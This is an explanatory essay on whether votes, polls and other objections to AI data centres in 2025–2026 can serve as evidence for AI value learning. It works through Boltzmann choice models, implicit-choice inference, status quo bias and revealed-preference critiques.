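# Objections to AI deployment as evidence about human values

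## What people object to, and what value learning is

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from what they choose and say, so that it can act on those values. It is one part of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want of them. Researchers in this field mostly draw on the choices people make while using a system or rating its answers. In 2025 and 2026, many people also made choices about whether to have the technology at all. They voted against it, signed petitions, went to court, or did not use it. It is an open question what, if anything, a value-learning system should infer from such choices.

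Joliet, an Illinois city south-west of Chicago, shows the difficulty. In November 2026 its voters answered an advisory question on whether the city council should approve data centres, the large computing facilities in which companies train and run AI models. Nearly 80% voted no, according to *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026). The ballot did not ask about chatbot use, but many of those voters probably use one, because many Americans who oppose data centres also use AI. *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers*, by the polling firm Verasight, reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 adults. About 73% used AI at least once a month and 62% opposed building more data centres in the country. Because those shares total about 135%, more than a third of the sample must have done both.

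Using AI may not soften the opposition. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month opposed a data centre in their area, compared with 60% of both light and heavy users. Researchers at Caltech found instead that moderate and heavy users were about 20% more supportive than others, so the evidence is mixed. Either way, a system that learned only from usage logs would infer that AI users who oppose data centres want AI, while one that learned only from election returns would infer nearly the opposite.

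### Preferences, values and complaints

A preference is a ranking of options, such as tea over coffee or one draft of a letter over another. The ranking only makes sense relative to the options the person had, which economists call the choice set. A value is something a person cares about, like privacy or a quiet street, that explains many of their preferences and helps to predict new ones. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from someone's choices, and a stated preference is one the person reports when asked.

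The same preference can have different sources. Suppose a resident votes against a data centre because she expects it to raise her electricity bill, but would vote for it if she expected her bill to fall. Her vote depends on a forecast as well as on how much she cares about money. Her neighbour would vote no whatever happened to her own bill. Their ballots look the same, but a value learner that inferred the same values from both would be wrong about at least one of the women.

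The best-known method for putting human preferences into a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two outputs of a model and pick the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs by how much people are likely to prefer them, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. This can teach the system a lot about the tone, accuracy and helpfulness people prefer. But a rater who compares two machine-written summaries of a patient's file can only report which summary is better, and has no way to report that a machine should not be reading the file.

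A user's complaint that a chatbot was rude, or got a date wrong, has the same limit. It concerns how the system behaves in use, and a better answer would resolve it. An objection to deployment is an act or statement against putting the technology into use. Better answers may not resolve such an objection. The voters of Joliet, for example, were not objecting to the quality of a chatbot's answers.

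### The forms objections take

Answering a pollster is the easiest way to object, since it takes a minute and commits nobody to anything. Signing a petition at least attaches a name to the view. More than 700 people signed one for a ban on data centres in Oneonta, New York, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*. Votes carry more weight, but their force varies a good deal. Joliet's vote was only advisory to the council. *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections* (O'Connor, 2026) describes votes that imposed bans, including a permanent one in North Berwick.

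Voters can also remove officials, as they did with four council members in Festus, Missouri, over a data-centre plan, according to *The People Have Spoken* by the campaign group Food & Water Action. Elsewhere in the state, residents around the small town of New Florence sued their county to stop an Amazon project, according to Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet. Workers can strike, as Hollywood's screenwriters did for almost five months in 2023, partly over the studios' use of AI in writing scripts. Consumers can boycott a product or a company.

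Another form is simply not using AI. In the Annenberg survey, 21% of adults had not used it in the past month. This form is the hardest to interpret, because people who refuse AI on principle and people who have never had a reason to try it both leave no trace.

### What they are against

Most of the organised objection in 2026 was to data centres, and money was a large part of it. Mike Greenfield, whose firm Embold Research runs Heatmap's polls, told Pluribus News that the opposition is "mostly about energy costs", and that people make the connection "rightly or wrongly". The worry has some basis. NationofChange cites an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, of 130 transmission projects in the PJM region, a large electricity market in the eastern United States. The projects' sole purpose was to connect private data centres, and more than 95% of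 their roughly $4.3 billion cost went into general charges that all retail customers pay. Individual bills are weaker evidence. One Oneonta resident compared a bill of about $250 in October 2025 with one of about $529 in July 2026, but electricity use can differ between autumn and summer.

People also object to how decisions are made. In *Data Center National Polling* (2026), commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 77% of registered voters said they were concerned about higher electricity bills, and the same share about deals cut without public input. Every item on the group's list, including noise, drew 73% or more, so the poll is a poor basis for ranking the concerns. Some opponents openly give private reasons. Kelly Harrison, who has gone to council meetings in Pennsylvania to oppose a large project, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of her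 concerns were "selfish": she expected her home to lose value and the site to be loud.

Other objections concern what AI does once it is deployed. Annenberg asked people what effect they expect AI to have in 13 areas and subtracted the negative answers from the positive. Personal privacy and data security scored lowest, at minus 63 points, followed by children's safety online (minus 50) and jobs (minus 46). Only medical research had a positive score, at plus 41. Writers and artists object to companies training models on their work and selling imitations of it. Another group fears that people will lose control of AI systems altogether.

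Anyone who wants to infer values from opposition to data centres needs to know how much of it is really about AI. In June 2026, Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, published a poll that KFGO, a North Dakota radio station, carried with the interpretation that data centres have become a stand-in for broader anger about AI. The poll's finding that only 8% of opponents knew of a data centre near their home, reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), fits this interpretation well.

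Anger about AI explains the Annenberg figures less well. Between the February–March survey and the June–July survey, opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% to 61%, but the share expecting AI to be bad for the country did not rise (it was 42%, then 39%, a difference within the margin of error). Anger about AI may account for some of the opposition, but it doesn't easily explain the increase. Beliefs about data centres themselves did change. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults, found that from January to August the share calling data centres mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, and the share calling them mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% to 49%.

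### How much opposition there is

Embold Research's polling for Heatmap Pro is the most useful series because its wording has stayed the same. In August 2025, 42% of respondents opposed a data centre near where they live and about 43% supported one. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, 71% in May and 75% in August. The August 2026 poll covered 2,045 registered voters, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. Strong support fell from 13% to 4% over the year. Opposition rose most between February and May, roughly when Annenberg measured its 12-point rise using a different question and sample.

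The trend in opposition is more trustworthy than the level, which varies widely between polls. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported for the polling company Gallup that seven in ten Americans were opposed, with 48% of all Americans strongly opposed. The fieldwork was in early March, and 27% were in favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), so very few people took neither side. In Annenberg's spring survey, conducted at nearly the same time, only 49% were opposed. Respondents could also answer that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, which probably explains much of the gap, although Gallup's question also mentioned AI and Annenberg's did not. Opposition was lower still in Milltown's poll, with 38% in support and 34% against. Even there, 49% wanted a moratorium,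 a temporary halt to construction, so some people who would accept a data centre nearby still want a pause first.

Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) describes a survey in which data centres had the least support of ten kinds of development, which suggests that opposition to them may be only partly the usual dislike of having anything built nearby. Data centres had 26% support, compared with 35% for a power plant or other electrical infrastructure and 58% for new housing. Nearly half of the respondents (49%) would rather leave the land empty than have a data centre there, even if the land had no other viable use. These are all polls of Americans and should not be read as the opinion of people in other countries.

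Ballot results were more lopsided. American voters decided 45 local measures on data centres in November 2026 (other counts are nearer 40), according to *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026), and the industry's side won one. It won in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where 325 of 430 voters rejected a charter amendment that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for industrial projects. But work on a data centre there had begun more than a year earlier, and a resident could vote against the amendment without being glad of the data centre.

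Heatmap Pro counts more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned data centres. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, the council removed data centres from a redevelopment plan and restored a park to it after hundreds of residents turned up to object. Delays to larger projects are harder to attribute to local opposition. Peter Gardett, who runs an energy research firm, told Heatmap that several large projects in the PJM region look fully financed on paper but are in "cold storage". He attributed this to uncertainty about what will happen to large electricity users there, and local opposition is only one part of that uncertainty.

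States have moved more slowly than towns. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, saying she would have signed a version that exempted a project at a former mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Voters seem more supportive of a halt than politicians are. In Heatmap's May poll, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported a national one.

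New York is the state that people most often credit with a moratorium, but its pause is narrower than that word suggests. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62, of 14 July 2026, directs the state's environmental department to stop processing certain discretionary permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The order does not ban construction. Local permits continue, and projects that need no discretionary state approval may go ahead, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The pause lasts until the state finishes an environmental study, for which the order sets no deadline, though NationofChange describes the pause as lasting up to a year. The legislature's tougher bill would stop new permits for a year for data centres above 20 megawatts and require a public hearing before any later approval, according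 to the New York State Senate. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reported that the bill passed in June and that the governor had still not signed it on 2 December. New York governors typically have until the end of the year to act on a bill.

### Three answers

One answer is that objections are evidence of what people value, and a value learner should use them like any other evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell comes close to this in *Human Compatible* (2019), which proposes that machines should start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Russell was not writing about referendums, but voting is a form of behaviour. A value learner can use objections as evidence without taking them at face value. Harrison's opposition in Pennsylvania would be evidence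 about how much she minds noise and a fall in the price of her house, and perhaps not about AI at all.

Another answer is that objections are mostly noise, error or bias. Donald Trump has said something like this bluntly, accusing communities that block data centres of choosing poverty, as TechRadar reported. Josh Levi, who heads the industry's main trade group, says more gently that the industry needs to communicate better. Some evidence suggests that people lack information. Few Americans claim to know a lot about data centres, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*. When the Rainey Center, a policy group, gave voters a statement about how data centres recycle water, 37% became more supportive and 6% less. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the statement gave only the favourable side. A statement giving only the unfavourable side might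 well have moved people the other way, and it would then be odd to call only one of the two shifts a correction.

The remaining answer is that an objection is a decision, and others should respect it whatever it reveals about the people who made it. Amanda Swartz, whose husband led the campaign in Harwood, told Rogelberg that "people deserve a say in projects of this scope". Hochul used a similar principle in May to resist a statewide halt, calling data centres "a local decision for municipalities". On this view, nobody has to show that the voters of Joliet were right about water or electricity before the council acts on the result.

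A person can consistently hold more than one of these answers, for example by thinking that a town misjudged the effect on its bills and that the developer should leave anyway. The answers differ on what could overturn a "no". If it is evidence, enough evidence on the other side, such as years of people happily using chatbots, could outweigh it, but if it is a decision, only the people who made it, or someone with authority over them, can take it back.

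## How an objection becomes evidence in a model of choice

If objections are evidence, a value learner needs a rule for how far one "no" vote should shift its estimate of what a town wants. Researchers usually take the rule from a model of noisy choice, in which people tend to pick the option they value most but sometimes slip. They call it the Boltzmann model, after a formula from physics. In this model the probability that a person picks option c is

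P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × U) over every option the person had)

U(c) is the expected utility of c, meaning how good, on average, the person thinks its possible results would be. The exponential function turns a small advantage in utility into a slightly higher chance of being picked and a large one into near certainty. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

β measures how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they pick at random, so their choices reveal nothing, and as β grows they come close to never slipping. If one option is better by a single unit, a person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time.

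The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer people's values from their choices. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis about what people value, multiplies each probability by the chance that people with those values would make the observed choice, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose that a data centre is worth either v = +1 or v = −1 to a town, that the learner assigns each value a probability of 0.50, that refusing is worth 0, and that β = 1. A resident would vote no with probability 0.73 if v = −1 and 0.27 if v = +1, so a "no" vote raises the learner's probability that v = −1 from 0.50 to 0.73. Each further "no" multiplies the odds that v = −1 by about 2.7, and three of them bring the probability to 0.95. This holds only if the votes are independent, so three votes from neighbours who relied on the same mistaken leaflet would count for less.

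Chatbot developers use the same formula. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule for RLHF, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and logistic(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the top and bottom divided by exp(β × r₁). Mathematically, a learner can therefore use a referendum the same way it uses a comparison of two summaries, although the options people choose between are different.

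### Acts that do not look like choices

A protest doesn't come with a list of options, as a ballot does. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argued in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a learner can treat many kinds of behaviour as a choice from a set of options that nobody wrote down. The learner needs to know what the options were and what each would have led to. They call the link from an option to its results the grounding.

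When someone pushes a robot's arm off its path, for instance, the options are all the pushes the person could have given. The grounding turns each push into a new path, close to the old one but passing through the point where the person moved the arm. When someone demonstrates a task, the options are all the ways they could have done it. When someone gives an instruction, the options are all the instructions they could have given. A robot that stood still would obey "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

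Suppose a resident spends an evening at a council meeting opposing a data centre, when she could have stayed at home. Giving up the evening was a loss of 0.1 units to her, and she thought one more person in the room would raise the chance of a refusal by two percentage points. Going was worth it only if she valued a refusal at 5 units or more, since 2% of 5 is 0.1. If she thought her presence would raise the chance by 20 points, the threshold falls to 0.5 units. If she went mainly to stand with her neighbours, her attendance doesn't imply any minimum value. Her attendance is therefore evidence of a strong objection or a mild one, depending on a forecast that the learner cannot observe. Someone who stayed at home because she thought the council had already decided may object just as strongly.

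Grounding can reverse what a "no" vote is evidence for. In Joliet, a "no" was a vote against data centres, but in Harwood it was a vote against extra checks on industrial projects. A learner that treated every "no" alike would miscount Harwood's "no" votes as objections.

The list of options matters as much. A Joliet voter who would have welcomed a data centre that paid for its own power lines had no way to say so on the ballot. If the learner assumes that the ballot offered this option, it will wrongly infer that she rejects such a data centre too. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes of this kind and finds that some do real damage while others are harmless on average. For example, wrongly including an option that hardly anyone would pick does little harm because it adds almost nothing to the sum in the formula. The paper also suggests that a robot could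 ask the person which options they had.

People may also compare a proposal with what they expected. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to whether it did better or worse than they expected, and their model treats a punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour. The New Brunswick residents who got a park restored to a redevelopment plan may have been comparing the data centre with that park. Their objection would then be weaker evidence about whether they would prefer a data centre to an empty lot.

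Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice of which kind of act to take, which they call the meta-choice, is also informative. A person who switches a robot off has decided against correcting it, which suggests that a correction would not have been enough. By the same reasoning, the residents around New Florence who sued their county revealed more than they would have by sending an email, because a lawsuit costs more. But they may have sued because they expected the county to ignore emails, in which case the lawsuit is partly evidence of how they saw the county.

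This kind of inference can work very well when the options are known. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use, in Google Maps. Researchers there estimated what travellers care about from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. A map shows which other roads a driver could have taken, but there is no comparable record of what else a protester could have done.

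### Values in the way things already are

A learner may be able to infer people's values without seeing them act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room and finds an unbroken vase in its way. The paper's algorithm considers many sets of values that Alice, who lives there, might have. For each set, it calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room in this state. If Alice did not care about vases, she would probably have knocked this one over by now, so she probably does care.

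They tested the idea in small simulated worlds. A robot told only to reach a purple door went around the vase. Another, given no task, found two apples in a basket and picked more. In a third test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so the robot inferred that she had no view about it and broke it on the way to its goal. The robot did better when it did not assume it knew where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that would have taken her past the vase.

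If no company ever offered to build a data centre in a town, its absence is not evidence of what residents want. New Brunswick's restored park is better evidence, because residents could have lost it and acted to keep it.

When the algorithm assumed that Alice had been acting for longer than she had, it still learned what to avoid but got worse at learning what she wanted done. If it assumes she had a hundred steps and she collected only two apples, she appears to have little interest in apples. A learner would make much the same mistake if it treated decades without AI data centres as decades of refusal, since for most of that time nobody was offering to build them.

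Other states of the world are good or bad even though nobody chose them. Shah and colleagues mention the oxygen in the air, which people want but did not put there. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), a later paper that extended the method to more complex simulated robots, gives the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The present state is good evidence of what people want only where they had the time and power to change it.

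Shah and colleagues also point out that the values their method infers will usually favour keeping things as they are. That default is sensible for a robot near a vase, but it nearly decides the question against a new technology in advance, because the technology was not there before. Many psychologists would call the same tendency in voters status quo bias.

### Value and bias in the same vote

Suppose that residents also feel a pull, s = 1, towards refusing just because it keeps things as they are. The pull raises the chance of a "no" without making refusal any better for the town. A resident now votes no with probability 0.88 if v = −1 and 0.50 if v = +1. One "no" therefore raises the learner's probability that v = −1 to only 0.64, compared with 0.73 without the pull, and three raise it to 0.85, compared with 0.95.

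A bias only slows the learner down if its size is known. After enough votes, the learner could tell the two cases apart, because about 88% would vote no in one and 50% in the other. But not knowing the size of the bias can prevent the learner from ever telling them apart. For example, 73% of votes would be no in a town with v = −1 and no pull, and also in a town with v = +1 and a pull of 2. If the learner starts by assigning these two explanations equal probability, it will still do so after a million votes.

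Votes alone determine only β(v − s), so they leave even the sign of v unknown. In Joliet, where nearly 80% voted no, β(v − s) is about −1.4, if for simplicity every voter had the same v and s. With β = 1, the result fits equally well whether data centres are worth −1.4 to voters who feel no pull, 0 to voters who feel a pull of 1.4, or 1 to voters who feel a pull of 2.4.

Even the figure of −1.4 depends on the Boltzmann assumption that people make mistakes less often when more is at stake. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what suits them, which fairly describes most towns facing their first data centre. Without a further assumption linking mistakes to stakes, their choices show which option they prefer but not by how much.

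Rawat and Rust show that the problem is general. Choices reveal differences in value between options but not their absolute values, so researchers usually assume a value for one option and measure the rest from there, as the example does by setting refusal to 0. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong one can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. Choices also depend on beliefs as well as values. Rawat and Rust cite a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve, but this relied on the safe assumption that the players wanted to win, and there is no equally safe assumption about what a voter wants from a data centre.

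One practical response is to give less weight to choices that look biased. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each rater's choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered β for the choices that seemed biased. They trained models on data in which three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer, and the adjusted models picked the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment. But their test questions had right answers, unlike the choice in a referendum. In one test question, people hear about a politically active woman called Linda and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

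The method could do harm if used on votes. Suppose a developer's bias detector classifies every "no" as status quo bias and lowers its β to 0.2, while a "yes" keeps β = 1. If three people vote no and one votes yes, the learner would assign a probability of 0.40 to the data centre being bad for the town, so one "yes" would outweigh three "no" votes. Lowering β is also the wrong correction in principle, because it treats votes as noisier, whereas status quo bias shifts them in one direction.

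### Why more behaviour is not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divided a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into acts and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So even knowing exactly what someone would do in every situation is not enough to work out what that person wants.

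Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find the right explanation of people's choices by picking the simplest one, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. One such explanation of a town's votes is that residents want nothing and vote by rote. Another is that they want exactly what they vote for and never make a mistake. A third is that they want the opposite of everything they vote for and always fail to get it. A believable account, in which people mostly know what they want but lean towards the familiar and misjudge their bills, is longer because it has to include the size of each bias.

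The proof that any reward function can fit any behaviour is sound, though they call it trivial. The claim that believable accounts are always more complex is less secure, because it is a conjecture, which they support with arguments about how intricate and variable human judgments of rationality are.

In their poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Opposite desires could explain her call. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably has weaker cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers.

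In ordinary life, people often agree about what others want because, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, they share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. The two researchers call these normative assumptions and say that observation alone cannot supply them. People rarely notice these assumptions, such as the assumption that a town does not vote against everything it wants. But the data-centre industry and its opponents make different assumptions about how much of a "no" vote is bias, and the votes alone cannot show which assumption is right.

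It might help to assume, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and that many of their mistakes come from those limits. A learner that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought, so a vote after months of hearings would count for more than an answer to a pollster. This seems reasonable, but it does not determine the size of s, because sticking with what you know can be a sensible way to save time. A busy voter might refuse a project without having formed any view of its merits.

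### When there is no preference to find

All of this assumes that v exists, which it may not. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the case of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, but they were not equal either. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

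A small improvement to one option can show whether the two are equal, because if they were, it should decide the matter. The student would probably have been just as torn had he learned that he would be a little more useful to the Free French than he thought. Some residents may be in the same position when they weigh a quiet valley against a school funded by data-centre taxes.

The Boltzmann formula cannot represent incomparable options, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If residents split evenly, the learner will allow for any pull and infer that v − s is zero, which means indifference. The small-improvement test is also harder to run on a noisy crowd than on one student. With β = 1, an extra benefit worth 0.1 would move indifferent voters only from 50% in favour to 52.5%, so a pollster would need thousands of respondents to detect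 the shift.

Incommensurability can also look like bias. A resident with no preference still has to vote, and she may vote to keep what she has. The developer offers to take $50 a year off her electricity bill, and she votes no again. A learner may attribute her votes to status quo pull, but she need not have made any mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people did have incomplete preferences. As Wang notes, a minority of philosophers think such choices are hard only because people do not know which option is better. If they are right, there is a v after all, but the resident does not know it.

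Wang thinks people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, and so form a preference they didn't have before. Council hearings might do this for a town's residents. A learner could then correctly infer what residents want after the vote but wrongly assume they had wanted it all along.

### What could break the tie

We can learn more by seeing how the same people choose under different conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify what they value, up to a constant, given a model of how they choose. A town might hold two ballots on a data centre, one of which has the developer pay all the grid costs. If "no" fell sharply on that ballot, electricity bills were probably a large part of the objection. If a change worth exactly 1 unit moved "no" from 73% to 50%, the learner could also infer that β = 1. It still could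 not infer s, the pull toward keeping things as they are, because refusing does that on both ballots. The method would therefore count that pull as part of what residents value.

To find s, researchers have to change which option is the status quo, as tests for status quo bias do. Suppose the data centre already exists and the vote is on whether to remove it. In the town with v = −1 and no pull, 73% would still vote against having it. In the town with v = +1 and a pull of 2, only about 5% would. This vote therefore distinguishes the two towns, which a million votes on the original question could not do. The calculation assumes that the pull is equally strong in both directions and that building the data centre did not change what it was worth. Either assumption could easily be false, since demolition costs money and people may come to rely on the taxes.

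Experiments on people are another option, but they have limits. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, modelled users who choose repeatedly and learn from the results. They proved that a user who misreads results at a fixed rate can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices per user did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

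The researchers then deliberately made an option fail. Simulated users with confirmation bias, who discount bad news about an option they already believe in, kept choosing it, while unbiased users gave up. It took 16 to 27 rounds to tell the two groups apart fairly reliably. The same test can fail for users who misread results at a fixed rate, and nobody has tried it on people. Biechy and colleagues want any such test to have consent and low stakes, and they say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, which rules out faking a town's electricity bills to see who changes their vote.

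Asking residents for their reasons is much easier than inferring them from votes. Residents can say what they thought their options were, what they expected a "no" to achieve, and whether they would accept the project on other terms. Counting votes could not have revealed Kelly Harrison's worries about noise and the price of her house. The learner still has to assume that she was candid and that she knows her own reasons. That is probably safe in her case, because she called her own concerns selfish, which people rarely do to make a better impression.

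## What using a technology shows about wanting it

The strongest argument for discounting people's objections to AI is that many of the people who object also use it. Telling a pollster that you dislike AI takes little effort and may sound principled. Using AI takes time and sometimes money, and someone who got nothing out of it could stop. The argument goes that if people's words and choices conflict, a value learner should trust the choices.

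Some people make sacrifices to object to AI, such as going on strike or spending evenings at council meetings, and people who think AI is immoral may be reluctant to use it even where it would help them. The argument does apply to the polls, but how far depends on whether people who use a technology and people who object to it are choosing between the same options.

### Choices as the only evidence

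The argument comes from revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938 in an attempt to rid economics of utility, which nobody could observe. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, Samuelson's theory starts from people's choices and treats a preference as a formal summary of them. Economists had previously started from preferences and worked out what people would choose. Samuelson's theory mainly requires choices to be consistent. If you take tea when you could have had coffee, you should never take coffee when you could have had tea.

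The economist Amartya Sen, the theory's best-known critic, used the prisoner's dilemma in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). Each of two suspects would get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent out of loyalty, their choices suggest that each prefers silence, though each would prefer the shorter sentence and is following a moral rule. Similarly, an illustrator who avoids image generators out of loyalty to other illustrators looks the same in usage data as one who finds the tools useless.

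In another of Sen's examples, a guest takes an apple from a basket of two but takes nothing when only one is left, because taking the last one would be rude. The guest's choices are inconsistent if the options are described as "apple" and "no apple", although the guest likes apples just as much both times.

According to Hédoin's paper *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, modern defenders of revealed preference theory consider such criticisms harmless. They may be right for some purposes, such as forecasting sales of AI subscriptions, which doesn't require knowing why people buy them. But a value learner needs to know why people choose what they do, because it is supposed to act on what they care about in situations where they have not yet chosen anything.

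In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that revealed preferences are the wrong target for an AI system. Gabriel points out that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and that people reveal preferences only about choices they face, which leaves out rare but important cases such as emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, because they are addicted, don't know the consequences or give too little weight to the future. They adapt to what they have, so someone with few opportunities may come to want very little. Some of their preferences are about how other people should live, and some are malicious. Gabriel therefore sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over what an AI system does, and would rather align AI with principles that people of different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

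Gabriel gives good reasons not to treat heavy use of chatbots as proof that chatbots are good for people. Most of these reasons also apply to objections, so they weaken the evidence from use without strengthening the evidence from objections. For example, a vote to keep AI out of a town's schools is partly a preference about how other people's children should learn, and voters can know as little about the consequences as users do.

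### Lower ratings, similar payments

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people's opinions of AI writing match what they will give up for it. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans, who read about the author Jason Brown and then began reading a short story presented as representative of his work. Half learned that ChatGPT had written it, while the rest could reasonably assume that Brown had. Both groups read the same text, generated by GPT-4.

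The story broke off halfway. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend transcribing text for it. The researchers drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much got the ending and gave up only the amount drawn. Since an offer doesn't affect the draw, people have no reason to offer more or less than the ending is worth to them.

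Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower on an index of seven qualities. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary between readers.) The largest drops were in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. Yet the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents (1.1%) and 0.04 minutes of work (1.7%). The AI group spent about 2% less time reading. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

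Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would have offered more for a human's story, and 1.5% said they would have offered more for an AI's. Among those who favoured human writing, 81.1% said it was more meaningful and 63.9% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. These participants rated the story about 0.5 standard deviations lower when it carried the AI label, but they offered about the same for it under either label.

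This is weaker evidence than it seems that people don't act on their stated dislike of AI writing. The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on their offers. Across all participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations would predict an offer only about 1.3 cents lower, which is within the experiment's margin of error. The payments also had no obvious connection to anyone's livelihood. A participant who wanted to support human writers would not have done so by giving up part of a bonus to read the end of this story.

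Abel and Johnson mention other limits. Participants made their offers after reading half the story, so the results may not apply to people who would refuse to start a story by an AI. They also chose in private, where nobody would notice them standing by a principle. And they may have read the AI version differently, since the share who remembered who said a certain line was 6.6 percentage points lower among those who read it.

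Even a much larger version of this experiment would show only whether people want to finish a story that already exists. A reader can want the ending and still prefer that publishers had never started selling machine-written fiction.

### Wanting it only because others have it

Economists have measured how far apart those two preferences can be for social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024, published in the American Economic Review in 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students what it would take to get them off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, whose average answers differed greatly across three situations.

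| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| You quit and everyone else stays | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| You quit, and the researchers have asked the other participating students at your university to quit for money | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| The researchers switch off the accounts of all participating students, including yours | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

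A value learner that saw only the top row would conclude that TikTok makes these students better off. The bottom row suggests that it makes them worse off. Both can be true, because the rows compare using TikTok with different alternatives. Write u(1, X) for the value to a student of using TikTok when a fraction X of others use it, and u(0, X) for the value of not using it. Set the value of a world where nobody uses it, u(0, 0), to zero. Then

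the value of using it, given that others do = u(1, X) − u(0, X) = $55

the value of its existing at all = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = −$24

Subtracting the first line from the second gives u(0, X) = −$79. Taken at face value, this means that the only student without TikTok is $79 worse off than if nobody had it, and that using TikTok recovers $55 of that loss. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average to switch it off for those who did, so the $79 estimate is at least plausible.

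Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product but would prefer that it didn't exist. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were in one, since they would have paid for the switch-off. When the researchers asked why students still used an app they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out. They also ran the experiment with map apps, where people who don't have the app are less excluded. Students wanted to keep those even when everyone else would lose them too, so the TikTok results probably don't just reflect a general dislike of phones or technology companies.

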